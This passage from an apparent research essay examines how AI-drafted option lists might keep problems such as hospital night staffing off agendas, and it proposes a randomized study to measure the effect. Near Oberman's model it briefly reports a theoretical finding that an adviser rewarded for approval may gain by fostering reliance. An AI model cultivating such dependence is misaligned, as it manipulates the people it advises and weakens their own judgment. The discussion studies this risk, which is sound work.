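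The developer's case is harder. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes how people use AI systems to exercise power over others by affecting their interests, their options, and their beliefs and desires. He thinks this power belongs to the people who design or deploy a system if they effectively control it. But the system itself very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The hospital's manager can rewrite her request and the committee can add whatever it likes, so by this test they keep most of the power over this one list.

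A developer, however, may influence the lists of thousands of hospitals at once. Lazar points out that a small effect on each of many people can add up to a lot of power over the whole group. In an evenly divided electorate, for example, moving each voter by a fraction of a percent could decide the result.

The developer would most resemble U.S. Steel if it had a stake in the omission and knew about it. For example, hospital managers who dislike proposals for more staff might buy the system, and the developer might train the model to avoid such proposals in order to keep them as customers. A developer that had no such plan, but heard complaints about missing staffing options and did nothing, would be more like the executives who agreed that Gary's air was terrible. A developer that could not have foreseen the problem would have the same excuse as the early cigarette companies Lukes discusses.

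### What did the behavioural feasible set measure?

The best recent evidence on the developer's role comes from *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), by Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements. Park uses the title phrase for the range of recommendations an AI system can realistically give after its vendor has aligned it, or trained it toward chosen values. An organization can change its prompts and procedures, and its staff can reword their questions, but neither can change the vendor's training.

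Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. In one, machines are due for maintenance but still technically comply with the rules. Option A is to delay the maintenance, and option B is to inspect the machines now and lose some production. In every dilemma, B fits values that vendors say they train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy. Park presented each dilemma to a model neutrally and then under three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profits, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen A. He collected 50 answers each time.

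Park counted a reversal when a model favored B under neutral conditions but chose A most of the time under pressure. He tested small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta before and after alignment.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favored B without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
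| Llama 3.1 after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

To measure how far pressure has to move a model, Park uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If *p* is the probability that the model chooses B without pressure, bringing it to an even split requires a shift of at least

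½ ln [1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))].

The shift needed is about 0.51 for a model that chooses B 90 times in 100 (*p* = 0.90) and about 1.61, or about three times as large, for one that chooses it 99 times in 100 (*p* = 0.99). As expected, the aligned Llama model reversed in two of the four dilemmas that needed a shift below 0.3 and in none of the nine that needed more than 1.

The two versions of Llama are good evidence that training changed the recommendations, because they share the same underlying model. But the reversal rates probably exaggerate how flexible the model was before alignment. It chose B 49 percent of the time on average, close enough to half that a tiny change could count as a reversal. On a dilemma about a promotion shortlist, for example, it went from choosing B 26 times in 50 to 24 times. Keeping the same recommendation is also not always a sign of constraint, since a competent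 human adviser might insist on inspecting the machines even after hearing that competitors had skipped their inspections.

The main limitation for the hospital case is that Park supplied both options every time. His experiment shows which option a model chooses, but not whether it would have proposed the inspection unprompted. A model might readily choose more night nurses when offered that option, yet never propose it.

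In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The model put shareholders first in 69 percent of answers before alignment and 28 percent afterwards. The figure for customers rose from 8 to 42 percent, and employees gained too. If hospital advice follows the same pattern, a vendor's training could make night staffing more likely to appear among the options, since it helps both staff and patients. The option left out might instead be one that saves money at their expense.

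Park also suggests, without testing the idea, that organizations may hand over to AI the disputes they would rather avoid, "converting a political negotiation into a technical output". A manager who dreads an argument about night shifts might well prefer a list of options that doesn't mention them.

### Fewer distinct ideas

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether models give much the same advice to everybody. They put seven common business tensions to several models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Whatever company the researchers described, the models mostly recommended standing out from competitors over selling a commodity, helping workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short term. This is worrying for the hospital, because its shortage of nurses at night is a local fact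 that such advice might not take into account. But these models, too, were mostly choosing between two known sides, which is easier than noticing a problem.

Experiments on brainstorming come closer, because the models produce the ideas themselves. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas from students for products costing under $50 with 200 from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Potential customers said they were more likely to buy the GPT-4 products, which were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth.

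But GPT-4's ideas resembled one another more than the students' did. The researchers used a computer to score similarity in meaning, with unrelated ideas scoring near 0 and identical ones scoring 1. The students' ideas averaged 0.22, and those from GPT-4 working without examples averaged 0.41. At least 80 percent of the gap remained after a model had rewritten every idea, so most of it came from the ideas' subjects rather than their style.

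Terwiesch and colleagues found that answers were more similar to one another with AI in all five datasets they examined, which came from four studies, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. In one dataset, participants identified unmet needs in an economy that reuses its materials. Their answers had an average similarity of 0.25 without GPT-4 and 0.45 to 0.64 with it, depending on the method. This result is the most relevant to agendas because participants were looking for problems rather than solutions.

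Even so, this measure can't show whether a list includes the important problem. Five proposals for changing nurses' shifts would look very similar, even though night staffing would be among them. Online check-in, cheaper parking, a new elevator, a fast lane and a discharge lounge would look much more diverse but leave it out. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that people can have abundant options but only the appearance of a meaningful choice, because an AI system has already influenced which futures seem realistic or responsible. Ji adds that discussions of human oversight usually concentrate on the professional who uses the system. In the hospital, that would mean studying the committee and overlooking the patients waiting at night.

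One of the brainstorming tests did look for particular ideas that a model had missed. The researchers measured how far each of the 200 student ideas was from the closest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The average distance fell from 0.55 with 100 AI ideas to 0.48 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.76 to 0.71. Some student ideas therefore stayed far from anything the model had produced. The researchers did not run the test in reverse to see what the students had missed.

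In the earlier comparison with GPT-4, student ideas that differed more from the model's tended to appeal less to customers. That is reassuring for a company looking for a product to sell, but less so for a hospital, where few people may care about a problem that affects only those who arrive after midnight.

### When AI widens the range

The loss of diversity depends heavily on how people use the models. Terwiesch and colleagues scored pools of 100 product ideas, with higher numbers meaning more diversity:

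| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four vendors, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o asked for one idea in each separate session | 0.452 |

The pooled models did not differ significantly from the students. Newer models were often, but not always, more diverse than GPT-4. o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 0.495 and produced an unusual number of desk organizers. All the models in these tests are more than a year old, so the exact scores may not hold for current ones.

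The personas are a promising remedy for the hospital. One example was a nursing student who works night shifts, and a manager who asked how the department looks to such a person would be much more likely to hear about the two nurses.

The result for separate sessions is more troubling, because it resembles what happens when many managers each ask the same system once. Each manager may get more options than she would have thought of alone, while the managers together consider fewer. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking night staffing. If they make their lists independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is about six in a million. If they all receive the same list, the chance is 30 percent. Gary's politicians had the example of East Chicago's ordinance next door, but a hospital whose neighbors use the same system may have no such example.

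Buying from different vendors might not help the hospitals. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across providers does not restore the lost structure, a less hopeful result than that of the product experiment. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so pooling may work for cheap student products and fail elsewhere. The newer study's more useful suggestion is that people come up with ideas first, in their native language, and then use AI to refine them. The hospital could ask its night nurses for a list before the manager asks the system for one.

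The effect also depends on whether the system asks questions or makes suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants developed initial ideas and then refined them with a language model. When the model asked questions, the refined ideas were more diverse than the initial ones. When it made suggestions, the range of ideas narrowed in a task about finding new uses for an object but stayed wide in a task about new products. The researchers think this may be because people inventing a product must first identify a real need, so they treat suggestions as inspiration. A system that asked "When are your waits longest?" might have brought up the night shift at once.

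### Do reviewers look beyond the list?

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how far doctors rely on the options an AI system gives them. They asked 228 critical care doctors to treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments in each case. The AI system looked up similar past patients and compared their death rates under different treatments; it was not a language model. Some doctors saw the one treatment it recommended, some saw two or three "options to consider", and others saw options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without help.

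Physicians chose one of the options to consider 38.5 percent of the time with AI, compared with 15.6 percent without it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But they chose a treatment that an expert panel rated best about as often with AI (47.9 percent) as without it (47.1 percent).

A single recommendation worked differently. Physicians who saw one chose a best treatment 56.3 percent of the time, although always following the advice would have given only 31.8 percent. Their improvement over working alone was not statistically significant. Still, when the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment, which shows that people can use bad advice as a starting point. One physician wrote that the AI made them think longer about the patient, as if somebody were watching.

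But every physician could still see the full menu. The hospital committee has only a list of five options and whatever its members can remember. If physicians lean toward the options an AI mentions even when the alternatives are on the same screen, a committee that has to come up with the alternatives itself might lean toward them more, though the experiment did not test this.

It also lasted a median of 18 minutes, too short to show whether people rely more on AI advice as they get used to it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical theory of that process. In his model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. Each round, ε changes according to

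ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the advice builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose the hospital committee starts with ε at 0, and that η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. After ten meetings it follows the AI draft about 54 percent of the time, and the figure eventually levels off at two-thirds. Members need not notice any change from one meeting to the next.

Oberman also shows that an adviser rewarded for each round's approval may gain by encouraging reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of his examples, encouraging reliance never benefits the adviser in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. These results are deduced from assumptions, not observed in any committee. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, as many of the physicians did when given poor recommendations.

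The study closest to the hospital example is *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), in which business users checked data analyses produced by an AI system. One task was to increase sales by adjusting factors such as advertising spending. The AI's analysis covered only amounts within the range the company had spent before, which ruled out the obvious idea of spending more on advertising than ever. Every participant missed this, though spotting it took no technical skill. Scheduling software could similarly rule out options for the night shift if it compared only staffing levels the hospital had already tried.

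The participants might have assumed the same limit if they had done the analysis themselves, so their failure does not show that the AI caused the omission. The researchers suggest that the AI's decision may have been buried in a paragraph, or that users may struggle to imagine alternatives to an AI's decisions. If the decision was buried, the hospital could ask the system to list each assumption on its own line. But if users struggle to imagine alternatives, a line reading "assumes two nurses at night" would not help much unless someone on the committee asked why there are only two.

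## How would one compare organizations with and without AI-drafted options?

A hospital committee that works from an AI-drafted list and never discusses problems on its night shift might have ignored them without the list too. To find out what difference the list made, a researcher needs to compare the committee with others whose hospitals have the same problems but which don't use AI-drafted lists. No published field study appears to have made this comparison, although several trials have developed parts of the method.

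### The nearest studies

The closest experiment is a laboratory study, *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 148 three-person teams to five schedules of access to a language model while they designed a product. Some teams had the model throughout, some never had it, and others had it only while searching for ideas or only while choosing among them. The researchers used logs to follow ideas from the first search to the final submission. Teams with early access began choosing with about 20 distinct ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without AI, and cut them to fewer than three proposals. Similar logs from a hospital committee could show whether night staffing was never raised, or was raised and rejected. But the researchers rated creativity, and a product-design task has no list of known problems that would show what a team left out.

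*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long randomized trial of more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers gave some patients access to generative AI, and their doctors' decisions moved toward the AI's advice. AI advice can therefore affect experts' decisions even when someone else asked for it. However, the trial covered decisions about patients who were already seeing a doctor, not problems that nobody raised.

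Workplace trials have mostly measured speed. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites one with more than 6,000 users in sixty organizations, in which people with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, finished documents 12 percent faster. By that measure, a memo finished sooner would be a success even if it left out the night shift.

The design below is a proposal. It combines features of these trials with Crenson's comparison of places that had the same problem.

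### Listing the problems first

Before anyone drafts options, the researchers would list each hospital's documented problems, using incident logs, waiting times, patients' complaints and inspection reports. They would need a rule for what counts as a problem, such as at least five reports in a year. Suppose they find twenty problems at each hospital. A panel of doctors and nurses would then rate how serious each problem is, without knowing which hospitals will get AI drafts.

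The researcher needs to write the list before reading the drafts, because someone who had already read them could always find something missing. Polsby's objection to studying non-events would then apply, since the researcher would be choosing which omissions to count. With a list written beforehand, the researcher could find that the drafts include everything on it.

The committees must not see the list, because giving them twenty problems would put all twenty on the agenda. But if the researchers find signs in the logs that patients could die at night, they can't ethically keep quiet for a year to see whether anyone mentions it. They would have to warn the hospital about any urgent danger and drop that problem from the count. The study would therefore provide more evidence about chronic problems than about the most dangerous ones.

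### Who gets the drafts?

The simplest comparison would match hospitals that already use AI drafts with similar hospitals that don't. But adopters often differ from other organizations before they adopt AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. The managers of such firms may also be better at noticing problems. A researcher can match firms on age and productivity much more easily than on how curious their managers are.

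It would be better to assign AI drafts at random. Researchers could pair hospitals of similar size, budget and record of problems, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the drafts. They would have to assign whole hospitals, or at least whole committees, because members of a committee share an agenda and one member's AI draft affects everybody. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, in which a random half of the clinicians at each clinic got an AI tool. Assigning individuals can work when clinicians treat their own patients.

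If every hospital wants the drafts, the researchers can randomize the date on which each one starts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a version of this that they call a "stepped double wedge". Some people have the tool throughout and some never do, while others start or stop at different times. Adapted to hospitals, and with one more group added, a year might look like this:

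| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | AI draft | AI draft | AI draft | AI draft |
| No prepared list | None | None | None | None |
| Late start | None | None | AI draft | AI draft |
| Withdrawal | AI draft | AI draft | None | None |
| List drafted by people | Staff draft | Staff draft | Staff draft | Staff draft |

In practice, the starting and stopping dates would vary more than they do in the table, so that no single event, such as a flu outbreak, coincided with all of them.

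One group of committees would get lists drafted by people, because any ready-made list might discourage a committee from looking further. The human drafters would get the same request, records and deadline as the AI system, and write lists of the same length. Suppose committees without a list raise 50 percent of their documented problems, those with a human-drafted list raise 42 percent, and those with an AI-drafted list raise 40 percent. Then 8 of the 10 points between the first and last groups come from having a list at all, but without the human-drafted group, researchers would attribute all 10 to AI.

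Committees should also receive their drafts at the same stage of their work. In the product-design experiment, teams that had the model for 15 minutes while searching for ideas did 0.62 standard deviations better than teams that had it for 15 minutes while selecting them. A draft that reaches a hospital committee before any discussion may likewise affect the agenda differently from one that arrives after members have made their own list.

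### Recording what people raise

The researchers would keep each request to the AI system, its first draft, every later version, the agendas, the minutes and the final decisions. The request matters as much as the draft. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had an AI system propose research topics. When the study stopped restricting the system to computer science and added a one-sentence hint about societal problems and open data, 14 of the 15 proposed topics shifted to that area. The study did not test removing the restriction without adding the hint, so the hint may not account for the whole shift. But a researcher who had kept only the topics might have attributed the pattern to the model rather than to the request.

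Two coders would then go through each hospital's papers and record what happened to each of the twenty problems. A problem counts as raised if it reached the agenda, even if the committee rejected every proposal about it, but not if it was only mentioned in an appendix.

The coders shouldn't know which hospitals used AI. The style of an AI draft might reveal this, so an assistant could rewrite every option list in the same plain format. With 112 hospitals and twenty problems each, the coders would have 2,240 cases to judge, and the researchers would be tempted to give the work to a language model. But in a study by Huang and colleagues, a panel of ten leading models detected that AI access had improved teams' work but missed the disadvantage of getting it late, which human experts had found. A model might do much of the coding, but people should check a random sample of it.

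### Tracing an omission

When a problem never reaches the agenda, the documents should show at what stage it was dropped. The manager's request may have ruled it out, the AI system may have left it out of the first draft, or a reviewer may have deleted it. If it was in the draft that reached the committee, the members may have passed over it.

If the first draft left the problem out, the researchers could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a hospital's draft omits night staffing. The researchers would first send the same request to the same system fifty more times. If night staffing appears in forty of the new drafts, the original omission was mostly chance. If it never appears, they could remove the phrase "without adding to payroll" from the request, and then attach the incident reports.

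If night staffing is still missing, the vendor's training is a more likely cause. The researchers could test this with some open models by running the versions from before and after alignment, as Park did with Llama. But the earlier version may write a poor list for other reasons, such as not following the request. Vendors of commercial systems usually don't release the earlier version, so the evidence about those systems would be less direct.

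These tests can't show why a reviewer deleted an option or why the manager added the phrase about payroll. The researchers would have to interview them both, preferably soon afterwards and in confidence. Only the manager could tell them whether she was anticipating the finance director's reaction or copying last year's template.

A further check uses drafts that nobody at the hospital sees. Penda's trial ran its AI tool in "shadow mode" for clinicians in the comparison group, recording when the tool would have alerted them. Similarly, a manager at a comparison hospital could write a request for options, and the researchers could keep the answer to themselves. They would then know which problems an AI draft would have omitted there. Suppose that the drafts include half of the documented problems, and that committees raise the following shares:

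| | Problems in the AI draft | Problems missing from it | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft kept from the committee | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Draft given to the committee | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Committees that received a draft raised the problems it left out less often than the problems it included, by 40 points. Committees that never saw a draft also raised the omitted problems less often, by 10 points, perhaps because people and AI systems both overlook dull or awkward subjects. The draft itself therefore accounts for only 30 of the 40 points. The table also suggests that the draft made committees slightly more likely to raise the problems it included and much less likely to raise the rest.

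### Taking the drafts away

If the drafts kept night staffing off the agenda, the issue should return when the hospital stops using them. This withdrawal test resembles Lukes's search for evidence in moments when power weakens. He took the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, whose example was the heavy losses the Church suffered when the French Revolution interrupted its contact with the faithful. Other things usually change at such moments too, as they did in Gaventa's valley. In the proposed study, the researchers would randomly choose which hospitals lose the drafts and when, so other changes would be no more likely at those hospitals than elsewhere.

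The committee may not go straight back to its old habits, however. Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a simple comparison would mix together. Suppose committees raise these shares of their documented problems in the same month:

| Committee's history | Problems raised |
|---|---|
| Never had AI drafts | 50% |
| Using its first AI draft | 46% |
| Has used AI drafts all year | 40% |
| Has just lost them after a year | 44% |

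The immediate effect of a draft is −4 points, from 50 to 46. Getting used to drafts has a further "habituation" effect of −6, from 46 to 40, for a total effect of −10. Committees that have just lost their drafts are still 6 points below those that never had them. Wang and Baiocchi call this gap the skilling effect, because it can show whether people have lost a skill while relying on a tool.

A researcher who only compared hospitals before and after the drafts were withdrawn would see a recovery of 4 points and might conclude that the drafts had done little harm. Comparing them with committees that never had drafts shows that the drafts did more harm than that, and that some of it remained after the drafts were withdrawn. The researchers should therefore keep observing for several months, since members may slowly start looking for problems again.

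A draft can also affect the committee's next meeting, even if the committee doesn't use one there, so it would be a mistake to save money by giving the same committee a draft at every other meeting. Wang and Baiocchi find that designs like this, which randomize individual decisions, give biased results when people's behavior changes with experience. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. Their calculations assume a tool that never changes and recommends a single decision, so they don't cover generative AI, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same ideas apply. Researchers running the comparison would at least need to use the same version of the AI system all year.

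After a hospital withdraws its AI drafts, a problem may also return to the agenda because it has become worse. If the night shift had eleven incident reports in the first six months and thirty in the next six, the committee might have taken up the problem with or without a draft. Researchers should be able to see this in the logs and at the hospitals that kept their drafts.

Governments sometimes ban an AI tool nationwide. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a 2024 working paper by David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky that used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study productivity. A researcher already collecting committee papers when such a ban began could use it as a withdrawal test, although every hospital in the country would lose the tool on the same day.

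### How many organizations would it take?

A small study could use matched pairs of hospitals and note which one in each pair raised fewer of its problems. If the drafts had no effect, either hospital would be equally likely to come out lower. The chance that all *n* pairs would point the same way is 2 × (½)*ⁿ*. For five pairs this is 6.25 percent, and for six it is 3.1 percent, which is below the usual limit of 5 percent. To pass this test, called a sign test, a study therefore needs at least six pairs if they all agree, or nine if one disagrees.

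Six pairs would probably not be enough, though. If AI drafts lower the share of problems raised from 50 to 40 percent, the hospital with drafts would have the lower share in only about 65 percent of pairs, because hospitals vary so much. This estimate uses the assumptions below and supposes that matching doesn't reduce the variation. The chance that the hospital with drafts has the lower share in all six pairs is then 0.65⁶, or about 8 percent. That result would be impressive evidence of an effect, but a mixed result would be almost uninformative.

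The larger study needs enough hospitals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. With the normal approximation, which treats the observed shares as if they followed a bell curve, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of problems raised without and with AI drafts. For a fall from 50 to 40 percent, this gives about 385 problems per group.

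But twenty problems from one hospital are not independent, since an open-minded committee will tend to raise more of them than a timid one. The intra-organization correlation ranges from 0, when outcomes within a hospital are no more alike than outcomes in different hospitals, to 1, when all outcomes within a hospital are the same. If it is 0.1, the number of problems needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs 385 × 2.9 ÷ 20, or about 56 hospitals.

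Nobody knows the true correlation for committees like these, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Intra-organization correlation | Hospitals per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 93 |

A pilot study would help to estimate the correlation between problems at the same hospital. Listing more problems at each hospital would not greatly reduce the number of hospitals needed. With a correlation of 0.1 and forty problems per hospital instead of twenty, each group would still need 48 hospitals.

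The figure of 56 is for comparing two groups. If the researchers compare AI drafts with staff drafts, and staff drafts with no list, they should use a stricter significance threshold for each test, because running two tests makes a false positive more likely. Halving the threshold to 2.5 percent raises the requirement to 68 hospitals per group, or 204 in all, before adding any for the late start and the withdrawal. A study of that size could still detect only differences of 10 points or more in either comparison. Distinguishing 42 percent with staff drafts from 40 percent with AI drafts would take almost 1,400 hospitals per group. A realistic study could therefore show that AI drafts are much worse than staff drafts, but not slightly worse.

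A large effect on one issue may be easier to find. Suppose night staffing is a documented problem at every hospital, and AI drafts reduce the share of committees that raise it from 30 to 5 percent. The formula gives 33 hospitals per group, with no adjustment for correlation because each hospital contributes one case.

If the researchers test twenty issues and report whichever one falls, they will often find one by chance. Dividing the 5 percent limit by twenty corrects for this but raises the requirement to 62 hospitals per group. These figures are a little low, because the normal approximation works poorly when only one or two hospitals in a group raise an issue. A test suited to such small counts would need roughly 40 to 45 hospitals instead of 33.

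### Are there still organizations without AI?

Most US businesses say they do not use AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in late October 2026, 24.2 percent of employers told the Census Bureau they used it in some business function, 61.9 percent said they did not, and 13.9 percent did not know. The share who did not know had jumped from 9.6 percent in the previous survey, around the time the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, though nobody has shown that the new wording caused the increase.

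Larger organizations use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the six surveys to early October, compared with 23.3 percent of those with fewer than five. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) uses the same Census data and reports 27.6 percent for health care and social assistance. This category includes many small practices, so the figure for hospitals may well be higher.

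Using AI somewhere in a business is also different from using it to draft options. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that 45 percent of those, or about 8 percent of all firms, used it in strategy and business development. If the 45 percent still holds, the share of all firms would now be about 11 percent, and some of those use AI for strategy without having it draft options. By this measure, plenty of organizations remain for a comparison group.

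Other surveys give much higher figures than the Census survey, in which about 18 percent of firms used AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 69 percent did. Part of the difference comes from size, because most American firms are tiny. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, their figure rose to 32 percent. The surveys also ask different people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work.

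This difference between firms and individuals is the main practical threat to the study. A hospital may have no AI system of its own while its managers draft options with ChatGPT. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in March 2025 and found a wide gap everywhere:

| | Workers who have used generative AI at work | Workers who say their organization has adopted AI |
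|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% |
| United States | 70% | 32% |
| European Union | 65% | 19% |
| South Africa | 84% | Just over 50% |

In the survey, 77 percent of supervisors had used AI, compared with 62 percent of other staff, and supervisors often prepare options. More than half of users had used it to write or review reports. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online survey platform, so their sample probably uses AI more than public workers in general. But the survey is well over a year old, and use has probably grown since.

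Choosing small organizations would not avoid the problem. Half of workers at small American businesses use AI, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. About 19 percent of them said employees had driven adoption, and 11 percent said the organization had.

Private use of AI drafts in the comparison group would make their effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 40 percent of the comparison hospitals privately use AI drafts and are affected in the same way as the others. The comparison group would then raise 46 percent of its problems on average instead of 50, so the difference between the groups would shrink from 10 points to 6. The study would need about 155 hospitals per group instead of 56. If 65 percent of the comparison hospitals used AI drafts, it would need about 450.

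The researchers could ask comparison hospitals to keep AI out of one committee's preparations for a year, which is easier to agree to than a hospital-wide ban. Staff may still use AI, so the researchers should ask them confidentially what they used. Managers who get a list drafted by people have less reason to use ChatGPT, so they may use AI less than managers who get no list.

There is also a statistical remedy. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that randomly gave customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. The study compared everyone offered access with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it, and then used the random offer to estimate the effect of actual use. In the hospital example, the groups differ by 6 points in problems raised and by 60 percentage points in the use of AI drafts, so the estimated effect of a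 draft is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points. This corrects the average but does not restore the lost precision. It also assumes that being chosen for the AI group affects the problems raised only by leading hospitals to use the drafts. If the staff of a chosen hospital start thinking harder about its problems because researchers are watching, the estimate will be wrong.

If nearly every organization eventually prepares its options with the same model, this comparison will no longer be possible. The market has not reached that point, but it is concentrated. Inc. Russia reports October 2026 figures from Ramp, a company that tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Among those that paid for AI, 44.8 percent used Anthropic's models and 40.6 percent used OpenAI's. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and some probably pay both companies.

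Concentration also limits what a trial could show while some hospitals still work without AI drafts. If all 56 hospitals in the AI group use the same model, the study has a good sample of hospitals but tests only one model, so its results might not apply to another vendor's system or to the same vendor's next version. Randomly assigning several models within the AI group would make the average more useful, but each model would have too few hospitals for a precise estimate of its own effect. Once every hospital uses AI drafts, withdrawing them from some hospitals may be the only way to create a comparison group, and the committees in that group would already have learned to rely on the drafts.

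### What a lower count might mean

A committee that raises fewer problems may be doing a better job, for example if an AI draft leads members to skip a squeaky trolley and spend the hour on infections, and patients benefit. The panel's ratings of seriousness, made before any drafting, help to distinguish this from neglect. The researchers could also show each committee its full list at the end of the year and ask which of the missing problems it would have wanted to discuss. If members choose night staffing, its absence was probably not a considered choice. Their answer is also direct evidence of what they would have discussed otherwise, although people who see a neglected problem in writing may be too embarrassed to call it unimportant.

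The count will miss problems that nobody documented. Nurses may have stopped filing reports because nothing came of them, so a hospital with a bad night shift could have a clean log. The researchers could look for such problems by interviewing night staff in confidence or sending observers to the department at night. They should do this at every hospital before they assign the drafts, since otherwise they might search harder in one group than in another. They would still miss any problem that no patient, nurse or observer has recognized.

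AI drafts may also raise subjects that people avoid. A junior manager may be afraid to propose cutting a senior surgeon's private clinic, but an AI system has no career to protect. If an AI draft proposes the cut first, the manager may be able to discuss it without seeming to attack anyone. The test should therefore be two-sided, so that it can detect a rise as well as a fall.

An average could hide both changes. Suppose five of a hospital's twenty problems are ones that staff are afraid to mention. Without AI drafts, committees raise 20 percent of those five and 60 percent of the other fifteen, for a total of ten. With AI drafts, they raise 50 percent of each kind, which is still ten. The main comparison would show no effect, even though the drafts had considerably changed which problems committees raised.

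The researchers should therefore decide in advance which problems are sensitive, perhaps by asking staff in confidence what they would hesitate to bring up, and analyze those problems separately. Under the same assumptions, about ten hospitals per group would be enough to detect a rise from 20 to 50 percent among the five sensitive problems. Detecting the fall from 60 to 50 percent among the other fifteen would take 62 hospitals per group.
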